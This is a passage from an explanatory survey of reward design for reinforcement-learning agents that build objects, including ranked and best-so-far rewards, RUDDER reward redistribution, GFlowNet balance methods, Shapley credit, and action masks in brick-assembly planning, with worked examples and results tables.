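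Such escapes are rare because the random changes must produce a better graph within a single batch. The method thus has its own version of the bridge problem. The agent can take any number of steps that look bad while building a graph, because only the finished graph counts. But if the finished graph is worse than the elite, the program discards it before the next batch, even if it could have led to a much better one.

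The task in these runs was to colour every edge between a given number of nodes with one of two colours while avoiding a certain pattern in each colour. The score was the number of forbidden patterns, so a score of 0 meant success. The method improved one known lower bound on such problems and gave the first lower bounds for three others. In one of them, the forbidden patterns were three triangles sharing an edge in the first colour and six in the second. The method found a valid colouring for 16 nodes, but hundreds of runs for 17 nodes ended with one to eight forbidden patterns. Ghebleh and colleagues could not tell whether a valid colouring for 17 nodes was impossible or another run would have found one.

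### Winning against recent results

AlphaZero learned games such as chess by playing against itself, so its opponent was always as strong as it was. An agent that packs boxes has no opponent, so *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) scores the agent's results against its own recent ones.

Their agent tries to pack a set of rectangles into the smallest possible rectangle, or a set of blocks into the smallest possible box. In two dimensions, the score of a finished packing is the width plus height of a square with the same area as the items, divided by the width plus height of the rectangle the agent used. If the items have a total area of 900, the square measures 30 × 30, so a packing that needs a 30 × 36 rectangle scores 60/66, or about 0.91. A perfect packing scores 1.

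The agent learns from how this score compares with recent scores, not from the score itself. The program stores the scores of the last 250 packings and calculates a threshold from them, such as the 75th percentile. A new packing earns +1 if it scores above the threshold and −1 if it scores below. If its score equals the threshold, the program picks +1 or −1 at random, because always giving +1 for ties would leave the agent no incentive to improve. A perfect packing always earns +1.

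The threshold rises as the agent improves, so a packing with a score of 0.91 may count as a win early in training and as a loss later. The rule also enlarges small differences among the highest scores. In the smallest two-dimensional problems, the next best score below 1 was 0.96, and an agent trained on the plain scores did not reliably learn to prefer perfect packings. Once the threshold is high enough, the difference in reward between these two packings grows from 0.04 to 2.

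During training on problems with 10 items, the agents with ranked rewards learned faster and packed better than the agent with plain scores, whichever percentile set the threshold. These agents used tree search, with 300 simulated continuations for each move. Laterre and colleagues also tested the trained networks without the search, and the results were less uniform:

| Reward used in training | 2D, 10 items | 2D, 50 items | 3D, 10 items | 3D, 50 items |
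|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain final score | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| Ranked, 50th percentile | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| Ranked, 75th percentile | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.816 |
| Ranked, 90th percentile | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.817 |

In three dimensions, every ranked reward was clearly better than the plain score. In two dimensions the differences were small, and the 75th percentile, which had done best in training, was worse than the plain score.

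A ranked reward also changes the agent's objective. Suppose the threshold is 0.96. One policy always produces packings that score 0.95, so it always earns −1. Another scores 0.99 in 30% of cases and 0.50 in the rest, so it earns −0.4 on average. The agent learns to prefer the second policy, although its average score is only about 0.65. This suits a user who can generate many packings and keep the best, but not one who needs a good packing every time. Elite selection has the same bias, because it ignores everything below the cut.

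The comparison with recent results is fair only if the problems are similarly difficult. An agent may pack a difficult set of items very well and still earn −1 because the previous sets were easier. Laterre and colleagues consider their method suitable for problems of roughly equal difficulty. They made all their test problems by cutting up a square or cube, so a perfect packing always existed, and they acknowledge that this biases the tests.

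### Ranked rewards on one-dimensional bins

Later results on a different problem, one-dimensional bin packing, were much more uneven. Aydın quotes figures that Shi and colleagues published for ranked rewards with tree search. The table compares this method with a hierarchical reinforcement learning system with a graph pointer network and with the first-fit decreasing heuristic, using each one's gap to the best known number of bins.

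| Problem family | Ranked rewards with tree search | Hierarchical system | First-fit decreasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwerin 1 | 0.00% | 0.39% | 5.56% |
| Schwerin 2 | 0.33% | 0.38% | 4.90% |
| Scholl 2 | 6.81% | 7.04% | 3.01% |
| Wäscher | 6.86% | 7.86% | 5.45% |
| Scholl 3 | 12.82% | 13.88% | 6.06% |
| Falkenauer T | 17.92% | 19.08% | 14.69% |
| Scholl 1 | 27.43% | 27.73% | 0.47% |
| Hard28 | 38.19% | 38.08% | 1.20% |
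| Falkenauer U | 39.12% | 39.53% | 1.37% |

On Hard28, where the best packings use roughly 70 bins, a gap of 38% means about 27 extra bins, while the heuristic needs about one extra. On the two Schwerin families, however, the agent with ranked rewards found nearly optimal packings and easily beat the heuristic.

This agent did not transfer well to most families. The hierarchical system succeeded and failed on the same families, with almost the same gaps, so the cause is more likely to be something the two systems had in common, such as the problems they trained on, than the ranked reward. The ranked reward remains a possible cause because the families differ widely in item sizes and in the number of items, and the figures do not show how the agent would have done with a plain final score.

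### Paying only for a new best score

An agent that improves a complete solution can always return the best version it found, so later changes that make the solution worse do no harm. A *best-so-far reward* therefore equals the amount by which a new solution improves on the previous best, or 0 if it doesn't improve on it.

*Geometry-Aware Reinforcement Learning for 2D Irregular Nesting* (Lehuger and Henon-Just, 2026) compared this reward with the difference reward. Its agent arranges irregular polygons to fit into the smallest possible rectangle, a problem that arises when manufacturers cut circuit boards from a larger panel. The score is the occupancy, the share of the rectangle that the polygons cover. Every episode starts with a complete layout. At each step the agent picks one polygon, turns it and moves it to a place where it touches the others without overlapping them.

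Suppose the layout starts at an occupancy of 70% and the agent makes four moves:

| Move | Occupancy | Difference reward | Best-so-far reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 66% | −4 | 0 |
| Second | 64% | −2 | 0 |
| Third | 75% | +11 | +5 |
| Fourth | 73% | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | +3 | +5 |

Without discounting, the difference rewards sum to the final occupancy minus the initial occupancy, and the best-so-far rewards sum to the peak occupancy minus the initial occupancy. The best-so-far total matches what the user wants, because the user keeps the 75% layout. It also doesn't penalize the two bad moves that made the third possible.

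With the same best-so-far reward, an agent building from scratch would receive no negative rewards on the bridge route in the brick example. It would earn 0 for each bridging brick and 0.417 in total. But like the Brick-by-Brick reward, this reward would not penalize damage from bricks the agent had to add after the peak, so it fits the goal only if the agent can stop at the peak or return to it.

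Lehuger and Henon-Just trained agents on sets of four polygons taken from the outlines of islands and continents. They then gave each agent a million episodes of 80 moves and recorded the best layout for each of 15 test problems. Average occupancy was 81.18% with the difference reward and 80.63% with the best-so-far reward. Sparrow, the strongest conventional method they tested, reached 81.07%, so the agent beat it only with the difference reward.

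The gap of 0.55 points is small, but it was the largest in their tests of individual design choices. Repeating the search with three random seeds changed each average by less than 0.1 points. These seeds varied only the search, not the training, so they do not measure how much two agents trained with the same reward would differ.

### When the peak stopped predicting the result

A possible explanation is that the best layout in one episode is a poor predictor of the best layout in a million. Lehuger and Henon-Just checked this by testing versions of the agent saved at different points in training. With the difference reward, the average peak in a single episode had a correlation of 0.99 with the result of the full search. With the best-so-far reward, the correlation was −0.33, so versions that reached higher peaks in single episodes tended to do slightly worse in the full search.

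The peak in one episode is a proxy, used in place of the true objective because it is easier to measure. It worked while the agent was trained on a different reward, because whatever made the agent better at arranging polygons raised both the single-episode peak and the result of the full search. Once the peak became the reward, the agent could also raise it in ways that did not help the full search. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

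Lehuger and Henon-Just do not identify what the agent did differently, but a simple example shows how a policy can do better in single episodes and still find a worse layout over a long search. Suppose one policy reaches an occupancy of 80% in every episode. Another usually reaches 70%, but finds an 85% layout once in 10,000 episodes. The first policy is far better in a typical episode. Over a million episodes, however, the second will almost certainly find the 85% layout, while the first never gets past 80%. Training on the single-episode peak therefore favours reliable, repetitive behaviour, even though a long search benefits from variety.

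A shortage of feedback may also have contributed. After the agent has found a good layout, most further moves earn a best-so-far reward of 0, whether they nearly beat the record or ruin the layout. The difference reward still differs between these moves. The experiment does not separate this effect from the change in the agent's objective.

Even under the difference reward, the single-episode peak was an excellent measure only for choosing among saved versions from the same training run. When Lehuger and Henon-Just pooled the versions from three runs, the correlation fell to 0.83, and a higher peak no longer reliably identified the better agent. To compare two designs, they had to run the full search, which took about 10 hours on eight graphics processors for each seed.

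## Learning the intermediate score from finished objects

An agent that receives only a final score has to work out which steps mattered. A second model can help by learning from many finished constructions how much each step tends to contribute to the score. The agent receives these estimates as a dense reward, so the designer has to write only the final score. But because the estimates are learned, they can mislead the agent just as a hand-written score can.

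### Rewarding changes in a forecast

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced *reward redistribution*, which moves the final reward to the steps that made it likely. A neural network predicts the final return after every step of the construction. The agent's reward for the first step is the first prediction, and its reward for each later step is the change in the prediction. At the end, the agent also receives a correction equal to the actual return minus the last prediction.

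In the earlier brick example, the short route, with one half-correct brick, ends with an IoU of 0.333, and the bridge route ends with 0.667. Suppose the final IoU is the only reward, γ is 1, and the network makes these predictions on the bridge route:

| Brick added on the bridge route | Predicted final IoU | Redistributed reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bridging brick | 0.45 | +0.450 | −0.050 |
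| Second bridging brick | 0.55 | +0.100 | −0.033 |
| First correct brick | 0.62 | +0.070 | +0.167 |
| Second correct brick | 0.65 | +0.030 | +0.167 |
| Third correct brick | 0.66 | +0.010 | +0.167 |
| Correction at the end | | +0.007 | |
| Total | | 0.667 | 0.417 |

If the network predicts 0.33 after the half-correct brick on the short route, that brick earns 0.33, and the agent can tell from its first reward that the bridge is the better choice. The difference reward at first makes the bridge look worse.

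The redistributed rewards add up to the actual return of every construction, so each policy keeps its expected return and the same policies remain best. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove this for any predictor, even a poor one, but the proof depends on the correction. Without it, the rewards add up to the network's last prediction, and the agent learns to build objects whose return the network overestimates. The method also assumes γ = 1, because under discounting, moving a reward to an earlier step would increase its weight.

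Algebraically, this is potential-based shaping with the prediction as the potential. The correction has the same effect as setting the final potential to zero. The method is new in that its potential comes from data, can depend on the whole sequence of steps, and changes as the network learns.

The redistribution is ideal when each prediction equals the expected return after that step under the agent's current policy. Future rewards then average zero at every step, so the agent can judge an action by its average immediate reward without estimating later ones.

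### How a forecast goes wrong

Even an accurate prediction reflects only how the agent builds now. If the agent usually fails to complete its bridges, the correct prediction after the first bridging brick might be only 0.20. That brick then earns less than the half-correct brick on the short route. The rewards on a completed bridge route would still add up to 0.667, but an agent that chooses actions by their immediate reward will rarely complete one.

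Prediction errors also create rewards for steps that don't change the expected return. Suppose the true expected return stays at 0.50 over two steps while the predictions go from 0.50 to 0.56 and then to 0.49. The agent earns +0.06 for the first step and −0.07 for the second. To reduce such errors, Arjona-Medina and colleagues use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a memory from step to step. Its errors at neighbouring steps tend to be similar, so they largely cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. A network that predicts from each state separately is more likely to produce false rewards.

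Another problem is that the finished object contains the results of all earlier steps, so a network could predict a building's quality from its last state without learning anything about the bricks that produced it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore train the network on the changes between consecutive steps.

The network needs many completed episodes, and some of them must have unusual returns. The program stores episodes whose returns the network predicted badly and trains on them more often. All this takes extra time, which may not be worthwhile when rewards arrive promptly. LSTMs also have trouble with very long sequences.

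### What the RUDDER experiments found

One artificial test resembles the bridge problem. The agent makes 20 moves, of which only the first two matter. The best pair of moves gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately and nothing later. Over 100 trials, RUDDER learned far faster than standard methods and several forms of potential-based shaping, and its advantage grew exponentially with the delay.

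The results on 52 Atari games were much less one-sided. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO and trained each version with three random seeds. RUDDER learned faster in 32 games and PPO alone in 20. At the end of training, RUDDER had the higher score in 29 games and PPO alone in 23. The gains were most prominent in games with long delays, such as Bowling. These tests cover delayed rewards in general, and none requires the agent to build an object.

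Later methods divide the return more simply. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that trains a model to give each step a reward, so that an episode's rewards add up to its return. Another fits the rewards of randomly chosen steps to the return, which takes less computation. The simplest splits the return equally and needs no predictor. On the bridge route, each of the five bricks would get a reward of 0.133. An equal split can't distinguish good bricks from bad ones within one construction, so the agent has to learn which are which by comparing many constructions.

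### Building objects in proportion to their reward

The methods described so far look for a single best policy. In the search for new drugs or crystals, however, the goal is often to generate many different high-scoring candidates, as *QFlowNet* (2026) explains. A *generative flow network* (GFlowNet) suits this goal because it learns to build each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward.

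Suppose an agent builds a tower in three steps from wide bricks (W) and narrow bricks (N), with at most one narrow brick per tower. Four towers are possible:

| Finished tower, from the bottom up | Reward | Energy | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| WWW | 4 | −1.39 | 1/2 |
| WWN | 2 | −0.69 | 1/4 |
| WNW | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| NWW | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |

The *energy* of an object is minus the natural logarithm of its reward, so objects with higher reward have lower energy. An agent that maximises reward would build only the tower WWW, while a correctly trained GFlowNet builds WWW half the time and the other towers the rest of the time.

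The *flow* through a partial tower is the total reward of the finished towers that pass through it. After one wide brick it is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and after two it is 4 + 2 = 6. The empty tower has a flow of 8, the sum of all rewards. The agent chooses each step with a probability equal to the next flow divided by the current one, so it builds WWW with probability

7/8 × 6/7 × 4/6 = 4/8.

The intermediate flows cancel, much as intermediate scores cancel in a telescoping sum.

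Here every partial tower has only one possible predecessor, but in many tasks the agent can reach the same object by adding the parts in different orders. A *backward policy* then divides the object's reward among these routes by giving each possible predecessor a probability. Without this division, the agent could build some objects too often because many routes lead to them.

In a real task there are too many objects to add up, so neural networks estimate the flows and the step probabilities. One training method, *detailed balance*, checks a single step at a time:

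flow before × probability of the step = flow after × backward probability.

For the first wide brick, this gives 8 × 7/8 = 7 × 1. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. Only finished objects have known flows, so information about their rewards reaches the early steps through a chain of estimates.

*Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced a method that checks the whole construction at once. In the example, the total flow (8) times the probability (1/2) must equal the reward (4). The final reward affects every step directly, but the training signal varies greatly from one construction to the next. *Subtrajectory balance* is a compromise that checks stretches of different lengths.

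All of these methods can work with terminal rewards alone. *QFlowNet*, for example, builds quantum circuits without scoring unfinished ones. The right proportions are guaranteed only if the balance equations hold exactly, and *When do GFlowNets learn the right distribution?* (Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) studies how violations distort those proportions. According to *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025), the number of constructions needed for training depends heavily on how well those constructions cover the routes that should be most probable.

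### Scoring partial objects without changing the proportions

*Better Training of GFlowNets with Local Credit and Incomplete Trajectories* (Pan, Malkin and colleagues, 2023) uses scores for partial objects to speed up this training. Its *forward-looking* GFlowNet assigns an energy to every partial object as well as every finished one, so the network has to learn only how the reward will change as the object is completed.

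In the tower example, suppose the designer gives the empty tower a provisional reward of 1, a single wide brick 2, and two wide bricks 3. The forward-looking flow is the ordinary flow divided by this provisional reward, so it is 7/2 = 3.5 after one wide brick and 6/3 = 2 after two. For a finished tower it is always 1. The balance equation for the second wide brick includes the rise in provisional reward from 2 to 3:

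3.5 × 6/7 = 2 × 1 × 3/2.

Both sides equal 3. The agent therefore gets information from each step before it finishes the tower.

Pan and colleagues prove that if these equations hold for every step, the agent builds finished objects in the right proportions. A misleading provisional reward does not change this. If the designer gave a single narrow brick a provisional reward of 10, the correct forward-looking flow would be 1/10 and the ordinary flow would still be 1.

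However, the network must learn to compensate for the bad score. If its forward-looking flows all started at 1, the narrow brick would have an estimated flow of 10 and the wide brick a flow of 2. Training would at first push the agent to start with the narrow brick 83% of the time, although the correct share is 12.5%. As with potential-based shaping, the guarantee covers the final policy but not the speed of learning.

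In Pan and colleagues' set-building experiments, the agent selected items from a collection of 30, 80 or 100. Each item had a fixed energy, and a set's energy was the sum of its items' energies. The forward-looking agent found better sets, and many more high-reward sets, than agents trained with ordinary detailed, trajectory or subtrajectory balance. The gap widened as the problem grew. The forward-looking agent did almost as well when trained only on incomplete sets as when trained with complete ones.

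This task is ideal for the method because the change in energy from adding an item is exactly what that item contributes to the finished set. In a harder test, Pan and colleagues' agent assembled molecules from building blocks, with 100 to 2,000 possible actions per step and about 10¹⁶ possible states. A pretrained network predicted how strongly each molecule would bind to a particular protein and could also score partial molecules. Over three random seeds, the forward-looking agent's 100 best molecules had a higher average reward and were more varied. Its probabilities of building test molecules also matched their rewards more closely.

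### Learning to divide the energy

*Learning Energy Decompositions for Partial Inference in GFlowNets* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2024) raises two objections to scoring partial objects directly. First, the score may take a lot of computation at every step or be undefined for an unfinished object. Second, it may give no information about the final result. In the paper's example, the agent fills a bag with nine items of five types. The energy is −1 if the bag contains seven identical items and 0 otherwise. A bag with six identical items is very promising but has the same energy as an empty bag.

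One method trains a network to assign an energy to each step so that the step energies add up to the energy of the finished object. The agent uses these step energies in place of the energy changes in the forward-looking equation, so only finished objects need a real score.

Many divisions give the right total, so Jang and colleagues favour an even one. During training, they randomly leave out some steps and require the average of the remaining step energies to match the final energy divided by the number of steps. For a successful bag, the target is −1/9. If every step has that energy, the average is right whichever steps are left out. If one step has the full −1 and the others have 0, the average becomes 0 whenever that step is missing. The network therefore learns to spread the credit, but it can still give steps different energies when the data support this.

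The division preserves the target proportions if the step energies add up exactly to the final energy in every construction, which never happens in practice. Jang and colleagues prove that correcting the remaining error at the end restores the guarantee, as in reward redistribution. In their experiments, though, they spread the error evenly over the steps, which worked better on the bag task. The same step can then receive different corrections in different constructions, and one set of flows generally can't satisfy all of them. Their proof does not cover this version, but the problem shrinks as the predictor becomes more accurate.

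Jang and colleagues tested the method with three random seeds per task:

| Task | Size | Result with learned step energies |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of items | Up to 15 items of 7 types, high reward for at least 7 of one type | Better than direct partial scores and terminal scores |
| Molecules | Up to 8 steps, with about 100 to 2,000 actions each | More high-scoring molecules and a better top 100 than all other methods tested |
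| RNA sequences | Up to 8 units | Clear improvement, while direct partial scores helped only slightly |
| Sets | 20 items from 30 | Similar to direct partial scores |
| Maximum independent set | 50 solutions sampled per test graph | Similar to direct partial scores |

In the last two tasks, the direct score already shows how much each step contributes, so a learned score can add little. The result is still encouraging because the network had to learn those contributions from finished objects.

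The forward-looking method can also require eight evaluations for a molecule built in eight steps, while learned step energies require only one. When Jang and colleagues compared agents after the same number of evaluations, the forward-looking agent no longer improved on ordinary subtrajectory balance. The extra evaluations matter little when a fast network supplies the score, but they could be impractical when each one requires a laboratory test or a long simulation.

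They also compared their way of dividing the energy with an LSTM based on RUDDER, an equal split, and the change in a simple energy predictor's output. Their method did best on both the set and molecule tasks. On sets, it did better when training left out some steps than when it used all of them, but leaving out too many could slow learning.

### Credit from later parts of a sequence

*Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (Wang, Lu and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to language models that write an object as a sequence. The model can stop after any symbol, so every prefix is also a possible finished object. But a prefix's score as a finished object may be a poor guide to what could follow.

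In one of the tasks used with RapTB, the model writes arithmetic expressions and earns 1 if the result is 24 and 0 otherwise. The expression "4 × 6" earns 1, but stopping after "4" or "4 ×" earns nothing. RapTB passes credit back from later parts of the sequence by combining the best score reached later with an average that gives distant scores less weight. Under the best-score component, "4" and "4 ×" would both receive a score of 1 because they led to a correct expression.

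These scores depend on a single observed continuation, so a poor beginning can receive credit for a lucky ending. They also no longer preserve the target proportions exactly. Wang and colleagues therefore keep trajectory balance as the main training objective and add the new scores with a limited weight. They prove an upper limit on how much this addition can increase the trajectory-balance loss of the best solution, and this limit falls to zero as the weight does.

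In another task, a model with about a billion parameters extended a given molecular core. Wang and colleagues measured the drug-likeness and diversity of the valid molecules:

| Training method | Valid molecules | Drug-likeness | Diversity | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 99.8% | 0.717 | 0.807 | 3.1 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 32.8% | 0.755 | 0.836 | 8.4 |
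| RapTB | 99.6% | 0.740 | 0.860 | 6.1 |
| RapTB with varied training examples | 98.8% | 0.844 | 0.898 | 7.4 |

Without the credit passed back from later parts, RapTB's drug-likeness fell to 0.716 and its diversity to 0.805, almost the same as with trajectory balance. This credit therefore accounts for most of RapTB's advantage on these two measures. But the largest gain in drug-likeness came from the last version, which selects good, varied examples of different lengths for the model to train on again.

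The arithmetic task separates the two effects more clearly. With the usual selection of high-reward examples, the model trained with trajectory balance found about 5 different correct expressions, and the one trained with RapTB found about 247. With the varied selection, the numbers rose to 642 and 1,337. When the researchers drew training examples from the full list of correct expressions, both methods found about 5,200. Better credit assignment helped most when good examples were scarce. *Partial GFlowNet* (2026) instead addresses scarcity by restricting exploration to small parts of a large space so that the agent can find high-reward regions more easily.

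Subtrajectory balance did badly even though it gives the most frequent feedback. It checks many overlapping stretches of the sequence and treats the end of each as a possible stopping point. Wang and colleagues found that the model could reduce its training error by changing the probability of stopping instead of choosing better symbols. In the arithmetic task, that probability was almost zero, and only 23% of the model's expressions were correct. A version that checked only stretches starting at the beginning of the sequence, and also estimated the total flow, was correct 99.9% of the time. The failure on molecules persisted in larger models, where 31% of molecules were valid at 3 billion parameters and 80% at 32 billion.

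### A second agent that adds reward

The methods above learn to divide a known final score. In *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023) instead train a second agent to create additional rewards. The first agent, the Controller, learns the task. The second, the Shaper, observes the same states and decides when to add a reward and how large it should be.

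The Shaper incurs a fixed penalty each time it switches the added reward on, so intervening benefits it only where the gain exceeds the penalty. It receives the Controller's total reward, plus a bonus whenever the Controller reaches a rarely visited state. This bonus encourages exploration but is not added directly to the Controller's reward.

The added rewards follow a pattern like potential-based shaping, to preserve the Controller's best policy. At each step, the Shaper chooses a number, and the Controller receives that number minus 1/γ times the previous one. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the Shaper chooses 0, 0.9 and 0. The added rewards are then 0, +0.9 and −1. Discounted to the first step, the last two become +0.81 and −0.81, which cancel. The Shaper can therefore encourage a particular step, but a later penalty offsets the bonus.

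Mguni and colleagues prove that the added reward doesn't change the Controller's best policy if these numbers are zero whenever that reward switches on or off. They also prove that the joint training converges, and they report better results than other shaping methods on difficult tasks with sparse rewards. An earlier approach they discuss learns only how strongly to apply a shaping function the designer has already written, while the Shaper starts without one.

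Because the Shaper starts from nothing, it has to learn which rewards help while the Controller is already learning from them. The Shaper's early choices may be poor, and the reward keeps changing as the Shaper improves. The guarantee about the best policy does not prevent a bad Shaper from slowing the search for it.

One option that Mguni and colleagues mention for the novelty bonus is to count how often the agent has visited a state. In construction tasks, large brick buildings rarely recur exactly, so nearly every partial building would count as new and earn the bonus, whether or not it was useful. The Shaper would need a novelty measure that recognises similar buildings.

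### Dividing credit among the parts of a sequence

When an agent adds items to a set, each item's marginal contribution depends on the order. The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, removes this dependence by averaging the item's contribution over all possible orders. In the earlier sensor example, where the first sensor contributed 6 and the second only 2, each sensor's Shapley value is 4, and the two add up to the correct total.

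The Shapley value also suits parts that are useful only together. Suppose a bridging brick and the target brick attached to it are worth 0 apart and 1 together. Each brick then gets 0.5, so the bridge receives credit even though laying it did not improve the score.

In *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Zhang (2025) proposes this division for language models. A *reward model* learns from human comparisons of complete responses and normally scores a response only when it is finished. Zhang's method, Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards (SCAR), divides that score among the response's words or phrases. If the shares add up to the full score and γ is 1, the best policy stays the same, as with reward redistribution.

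Zhang warns that the apparently simpler method of applying the reward model to each unfinished response and rewarding changes in its score often produces inaccurate rewards, because the model was not trained on partial sequences. For example, a response that begins with an objection and then answers it might score badly halfway through. A network trained to judge only finished molecules or buildings can have the same problem.

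Dividing a finished response's score among its parts still requires scoring incomplete versions, because an exact Shapley value depends on the value of every subset of the parts. A response with 20 phrases has 1,048,576 subsets, most of them with gaps. Grouping words into longer phrases or sampling only some subsets reduces the work, but a reward model may score a sentence with missing phrases even less reliably than one that stops early. In a building, removing a supporting brick can leave the bricks above it in mid-air, so the designer must also decide what such an impossible object is worth. A poor choice can give credit to the wrong parts even when the shares add up to the correct final score.

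## Enforcing building rules with penalties, masks and weighted rewards

A score such as IoU measures only the shape of a building, but a building must also satisfy rules. Two bricks cannot occupy the same space, the builder can use only the bricks in stock, each brick needs room to slide into place, and the structure must not collapse. A designer can enforce these rules with a penalty, which lowers the reward when the agent breaks one, or with an action mask, which removes forbidden placements before the agent chooses. The designer can also give each required quality its own reward and train the agent on a weighted sum.

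### What a penalty allows and a mask prevents

An agent may still break a rule if doing so earns more reward than the penalty takes away. Suppose a brick that fills an eighth of the target earns 0.125 and an overlap is penalised by 0.05. A brick that fills another eighth but overlaps an earlier brick still earns 0.075. If no legal brick earns more, an agent that maximises its return will place it. *VAM* (2026), a study of masks for language models that play chess, therefore treats a finite penalty as a soft constraint. As the penalty grows without limit, the best policy gives forbidden actions a probability of zero, just as a mask does, but the agent can learn at a very different speed with a penalty than with a mask.

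To apply a mask, the program replaces the neural network's score for each illegal action with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000. If four placements have equal scores, each has a probability of 25%. Masking one reduces its probability to practically zero and raises the other three to 33% each. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the usual policy gradient update is still correct for the masked policy. The update also doesn't change the illegal placement's score, so the agent learns nothing about that placement from the state where it was masked.

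Masks suit many kinds of construction. In *ZeroCode* (2026), an agent adds edges to a graph to build error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair damaged data. The mask prevents the agent from choosing edges it has already selected or edges that would violate the application's structural rules.

### Why agents learn slowly without a mask

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in a simple strategy game. The agent earns 1 each time a worker harvests a resource or brings one to the base, and an agent that masters the task earns 40. To do anything, the agent must first select a unit that can act. A random selection succeeds one time in 8 on the smallest map and one time in 288 on the largest. Huang and Ontañón tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid action, with four training runs per penalty.

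| Map size | Return with a mask | Best return with a penalty | Return with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 |

On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 eventually worked as well as the mask, while a penalty of 1 discouraged the agent from exploring. On the larger maps, most agents with a penalty above 0 learned to avoid invalid units but collected almost no resources.

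Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain part of the difficulty of learning without masks. Training makes an action less probable if it is invalid in the states the agent visits. Because the network uses the same parameters for every state, the action also becomes less probable in states the agent has not yet reached, where it may be valid and necessary. For example, placing the brick that closes an arch is invalid until both sides are standing. By the time the agent first builds both sides, it may have learned almost never to place that brick. This can happen even without an explicit penalty, as long as invalid actions are worse than valid ones.

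Zabounidis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the probability falls exponentially as these updates accumulate. They measured the effect in Craftax, a game with 43 actions. For an agent standing on a staircase, the probability of going down fell from about 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. The agents eventually recovered. With the best of three network types, the final return was 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, so the mask mainly saved training time in this game.

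An agent trained with a mask may come to depend on it. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask after training, the return in Craftax fell to −0.9. Huang and Ontañón's agents still earned between 17 and 34 without their mask. The difference may be because that mask covered only two of the eight parts of an action, so the agents had to learn the other rules themselves.

Zabounidis and colleagues address this by training the network to predict which actions are valid while it learns with the true mask. When these predictions replaced the mask, the best network type earned 43.2. This could help a robot that trains in a simulator, where legal placements can be computed, and then works where that information is unavailable.

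### Five building rules in one mask

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Aware Combinatorial Assembly Sequence Planning using Data-free Action Masking*, encode the rules of brick building in an action mask. Their agent receives a limited stock of bricks and a target shape made of cells. At each step it chooses a brick type, a position and an orientation. With a 48 × 48 base plate and five brick types, it can have more than a million possible actions.

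The reward for a brick is the share of the target that it newly fills. At the end, the agent receives 0 if it succeeds and minus infinity if it fails. Without discounting, a complete copy therefore has a return of exactly 1. The mask allows a placement only if it passes all five tests:

| Rule | Test |
|---|---|
| Task | Every cell of the new brick lies inside the target |
| Collision | None of its cells is already full |
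| Inventory | At least one brick of its type is left |
| Operability | The space directly above or directly below it is empty |
| Stability | After the placement, every brick has a stress score below 1 |

The operability test exists because a builder must push each brick in vertically. For the stability test, the program balances the forces on all the bricks and gives each one a stress score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means its connection is more likely to break. When a robot does the building, a sixth test checks that its gripper has enough room and that the structure can withstand the push.

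Liu and colleagues used four sets of shapes, 280 in all. They designed 10 difficult shapes by hand and generated 150 by making random placements that passed the mask. The other 120 came from StableLego, a dataset of brick models, and 20 of these made up the hard set. The original brick layouts for the hard set would collapse, so they checked by hand that some other sequence could produce each shape.

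They compared the full mask with weaker ones and with an agent that had only penalties. One of the weaker masks replaced the force calculation with a shortcut that accepts a structure if every brick has a connected path to the ground. They also gave the full mask to a tree search, which tries out possible continuations before each step. Every method had at most 60 steps per building. The table shows how often people could carry out the planned sequence with real bricks:

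| Method | Hand-made (10) | Generated (150) | StableLego (100) | Hard StableLego (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning with penalties only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Learning with task, collision and inventory rules | 0% | 22.7% | 18% | 0% |
| The same with the operability rule | 0% | 26.7% | 34% | 0% |
| The same with the stability shortcut | 30% | 92.7% | 80% | 70% |
| Learning with the full mask | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
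| Tree search with the full mask | 40% | 91.3% | 79% | 60% |

### Legal steps and finished buildings

All the agents with masks learned to fill the target, and their training returns reached 1, but many of their buildings would have collapsed. The reward measures only how much of the target is filled, so a building that falls down can earn as much as one that stands. With the stability shortcut, 44 of the 280 plans failed. A long overhang can have a connected path to the ground and still break at an overloaded joint.

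The full mask ensures that each step is legal, but not that the agent can finish. The tree search used the same mask and planned only valid steps, but it failed on 48 shapes, typically because it reached a dead end. The learning agent could avoid dead ends because it had made many attempts. But training took 30 to 60 minutes for one of the hand-made shapes, after which each step took about 0.2 seconds. The tree search needed no training but took about 15 seconds per step, or at most 15 minutes for a building of 60 bricks. With more time, it might have solved more shapes.

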